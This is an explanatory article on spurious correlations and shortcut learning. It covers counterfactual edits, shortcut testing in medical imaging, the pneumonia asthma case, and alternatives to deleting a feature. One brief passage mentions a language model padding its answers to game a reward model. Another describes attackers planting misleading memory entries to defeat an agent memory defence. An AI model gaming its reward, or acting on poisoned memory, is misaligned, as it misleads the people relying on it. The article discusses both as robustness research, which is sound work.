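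The best evidence about causes comes from experiments. *The Trap of Trajectory* replays simulated tasks, first with the suspected common cause held fixed and then with it free to vary. If the association appears only when the cause varies, and the statistical check supports this, the paper counts the association as spurious. A more direct experiment in the fridge example would send agents to the fridge first in a randomly chosen half of the replays. Online shopping and long conversations can't be replayed as easily, so a language model rewrites the record instead, and the result depends on the quality of the rewriting.

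*UNMASK* tests whether a classifier's prediction depends on the feature. A language model edits a text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the label associated with it falls significantly and by more than three points on average. The language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns found in sentence pairs, and RoBERTa relied on six. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 edits had preserved the label.

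The pattern most strongly linked to a label was "always" or a similar word in one sentence and "never" or a similar word in the other. It failed the test for both models. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did (7.9). The result was not significant because only 27 edited examples were available, too few to show that the models ignored the pattern.

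Another limit of this test is that a feature can appear unused and still be part of a signal the model needs. In film reviews, none of the eight patterns tested, which included words such as "excellent" and "terrible", had a significant effect on BERT. But an edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review unfavourable has to express the same opinion in other words, so the small effect may show only that BERT can also classify the new wording. Erasing all eight patterns from BERT's representation with LEACE reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

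Some features, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, are hard to edit out. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead give a network a second output that predicts age, and adjust its influence on training so that the network's shared layers retain more or less information about age. They train 125 versions and measure how accurately age can be recovered from each one, and how much each version's error rates vary with patients' age. If error rates vary more with age in the versions that retain more information about it, they conclude that the network uses age as a shortcut.

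The table shows three training sets for detecting fluid around the lungs and one for recognising acne. A negative correlation means versions with less information about age had more equal error rates.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | Shortcut |
| Fluid, age gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | Shortcut |
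| Fluid, ages balanced | About zero | 0.12 | None found |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | None found |

How well age could be recovered from a network was a poor guide to whether the network was unfair. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on data with the widened gap. A developer who removed age from every network that encoded it would therefore often be changing networks that showed little unfairness.

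However, the results for acne and for the original fluid data are too similar to support opposite conclusions, even though they fell on opposite sides of the usual threshold for significance. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. In the original fluid data, versions of the model with less information about age were slightly fairer but less accurate overall, so some of that information may have been legitimate. The evidence of a shortcut was clearer for an enlarged heart and patients' race, where some versions were fairer and just as accurate.

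### 4. Can anyone check the mechanism independently?

An explanation is most useful when it predicts something besides the pattern it was meant to explain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, doctors add a second reason why asthma patients survived pneumonia more often. Besides receiving aggressive care, these patients probably noticed breathing trouble early and sought help sooner.

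Hospital records could test both explanations. If aggressive care explains the pattern, asthma patients should have a smaller advantage in hospitals that send fewer of them to intensive care. If early arrival explains it, the advantage should shrink when we compare patients who arrived equally soon after their symptoms began. The answer matters because asthma patients who are sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but keep any benefit of having arrived early.

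Sometimes a feature is predictive because of how people record data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Zero is therefore a useful sign that a patient's pulse caused no concern, and deleting it as an error would discard that information. But if a hospital records every normal pulse, its data will contain values that were absent from the model's training data. A developer who knows why the zeros occur would know to convert those values to zero before using the model there.

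A plausible explanation for why a feature predicts the outcome is weak evidence that the link is real, since people can invent reasons for words that a computer has highlighted at random. The lack of an explanation doesn't prove the link is spurious either. A link that has held at many varied sites deserves more trust than one with an appealing explanation and data from one clinic.

### 5. Will people or adversaries manipulate it?

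A feature may stop predicting well once people know that it affects a decision. Suppose that in the example from site A, a lower predicted risk brings some benefit, and half of the people with the feature learn to hide it. Out of 100 people, 75 now appear not to have it, and 20 of those 75 have the outcome. The model predicts a 20% risk for this group, but the true figure is 26.7%. The feature still carries information, and refitting the model would correct the estimate until more people hide it.

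It matters whether changing the feature also changes the outcome. A borrower who pays off a debt to improve a credit score has probably become a safer borrower, but a language model that pads its answers to raise its reward model score has not become more helpful. The developer therefore needs the results of the third test, and some idea of how much effort or money it takes to change the feature and who would gain from changing it.

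Past data can't show the effects of cheating if nobody had a reason to cheat when the data were collected. The closest substitute is to ask people to try cheating. *The Trap of Trajectory* tested its own defence for agents' memories, which subtracts whatever the entries written during one step have in common. Attackers who knew the defence planted misleading entries to get around it. In one type of memory, they did the most damage by spreading the evidence thinly over many steps. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of agents with no memory. A test with attackers who didn't know the defence would not have revealed that weakness.

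### 6. Does it answer the question the decision poses?

Asthma passes most of the tests so far. It adds information, hospitals with the same policy would show the same link, doctors can explain it, and few patients would pretend to have it. But the model estimates the risk of death under usual care, while the decision depends on the risk at home.

Suppose 6% of asthma patients die under usual care, but 20% would die if sent home, and the hospital sends home anyone with an estimated risk below 8%. The model correctly estimates these patients' risk under usual care at 6%, so the hospital would send them home and more of them would die. Removing the asthma feature would raise their average estimate towards the overall death rate of about 11%, which would keep many of them in hospital. But a young asthma patient whose other readings look good could still fall below 8% and be sent home.

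If the hospital instead wanted to forecast how many pneumonia patients would die next month under its existing policy, the original estimate would be the right one. Whether the feature is safe to use therefore depends on the model's purpose. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk.

This test cannot decide whether a feature is fair to use. That needs a separate judgment, even when a feature answers the right question.

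### How to trial a removal

Even if the tests favour removal, the developer should compare models with and without the feature before adopting the change. They should first check that the feature has really gone. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, notes that a method meant to remove a bias can leave traces of it in a representation.

The developer should then both ablate the feature and retrain without it, since only a retrained model can learn to replace the lost information using other features. This substitution can be helpful or harmful, depending on why the developer removed the feature. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining changes the scores of the remaining features when they correlate with the missing one. In the pneumonia model, retraining without asthma might transfer some of its misleading link to lower risk to wheezing or chronic lung disease,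 whereas ablating asthma leaves their scores unchanged.

An ablation test needs a baseline that differs only in the removed feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the language model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder's copy of the model's internal activity is never perfect, so they compared the copy before and after removing a feature. Comparing the altered copy with the original activity would have counted copying errors as part of the feature's effect. They also found that removing a feature rarely changed the model's output in the same way in every context. An average effect near zero could therefore hide large effects in opposite directions, so the developer should also check individual cases.

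Another control is to remove random sets of features of the same size. If the developer erased 20 directions from a representation, the control should instead erase 20 random directions that account for a similar share of its variation, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Suppose erasing the chosen directions lowers accuracy by 3.0 points. If erasing the random sets lowers it by 2.5 to 3.5 points, the loss is little evidence about the erased concept, because removing any similar amount of the representation does about as much damage. If the random sets lower it by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, the chosen directions contained information needed for the task. This control would have helped with the word-overlap experiments, where erasure took about 300 rounds. For columns in a table, the random sets should match the removed set in the number of columns and in how well each column predicts the target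 alone.

The developer should report calibration, missed cases and false alarms for each group as well as overall accuracy, which can hide large errors for one group, as it did when researchers removed race from the breast cancer model. Each figure should include its uncertainty, because a small group's results can appear to improve or worsen by chance.

The comparison should also include shifted data. Tanaka and colleagues shifted theirs by stretching the scores in their optimisation problems. Stretching doesn't affect search algorithms that use only the order of the scores, so a sound model should predict their performance as well as before. The table shows R², the share of variation in the target that each model explained, for two such algorithms.

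| Features used | Original problems | Stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All features of the scores | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only features that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The same kinds of features, computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Removing the scores looks like a serious mistake on ordinary test data, but it nearly doubles R² on the stretched problems. Replacing the scores with their ranks does better still, because ranks keep the order information that deletion discards. The last column matters more the more often the model will meet problems whose scores are scaled so differently from those in training.

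### Alternatives to deletion

Using ranks is one way to keep the useful part of a feature and drop the part that is likely to fail. If a link might break, the developer can also give the feature less weight. In the earlier example with two noisy measurements, reducing the weight beat deletion on average even at the 45% threshold, where full use and deletion tied. If the feature can be used in training but not in the final model, robust self-training can transfer some of its signal to that model.

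A developer who knows that part of a model is wrong can correct it. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues adds up separate scores, so a doctor can set the score for asthma to zero or make it raise the predicted risk. Making it raise the risk uses medical knowledge missing from the data, but somebody has to decide how large the increase should be. The 1990s team had also considered changing the recorded outcome of every asthma patient to death, which would have treated aggressive care as a fatal result.

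Another option is to leave a network's internal features in place and retrain only its final layer, using data in which the suspect pattern is equally common for every label. *UNMASK* tested this on a BERT classifier for toxic comments, with groups defined by label and the identity mentioned. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Erasing the patterns with LEACE raised worst-group accuracy only to 65.4%. But on sentence pairs, retraining BERT's final layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more reliable, so this method also needs to be tested before use.

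Finally, the developer can keep an unstable feature and learn its meaning afresh in each place. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* does this without labels from the new place, by letting a stable feature supply approximate ones. In its coloured digits, shape gives the right answer 75% of the time. Suppose the two classes are equally common in a new place, and 90% of the red digits there belong to class 1. The shape-based predictor will assign class 1 to

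0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

of the red digits. Taken at face value, that understates the link. Since the predictor is known to be wrong a quarter of the time, the developer can recover the true figure:

(0.70 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 90%.

Shape and colour can then be combined. A red digit has a 96% chance of belonging to class 1 if its shape also suggests class 1, and a 75% chance if its shape suggests the other class. The colour predictor has to be trained separately, because a model trained on both features with labels that came from shape could fit those labels perfectly using shape alone and learn to ignore colour.

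The correction assumes that shape is equally reliable for red and green digits of the same class. If people who write carelessly prefer red ink, shape might predict the class correctly for only 60% of red digits. The predictor would then assign class 1 to 58% of them, and the corrected estimate would be 66% instead of 90%. The developer couldn't detect this error from the unlabelled digits alone, but labelling 50 red ones by hand would probably reveal it.
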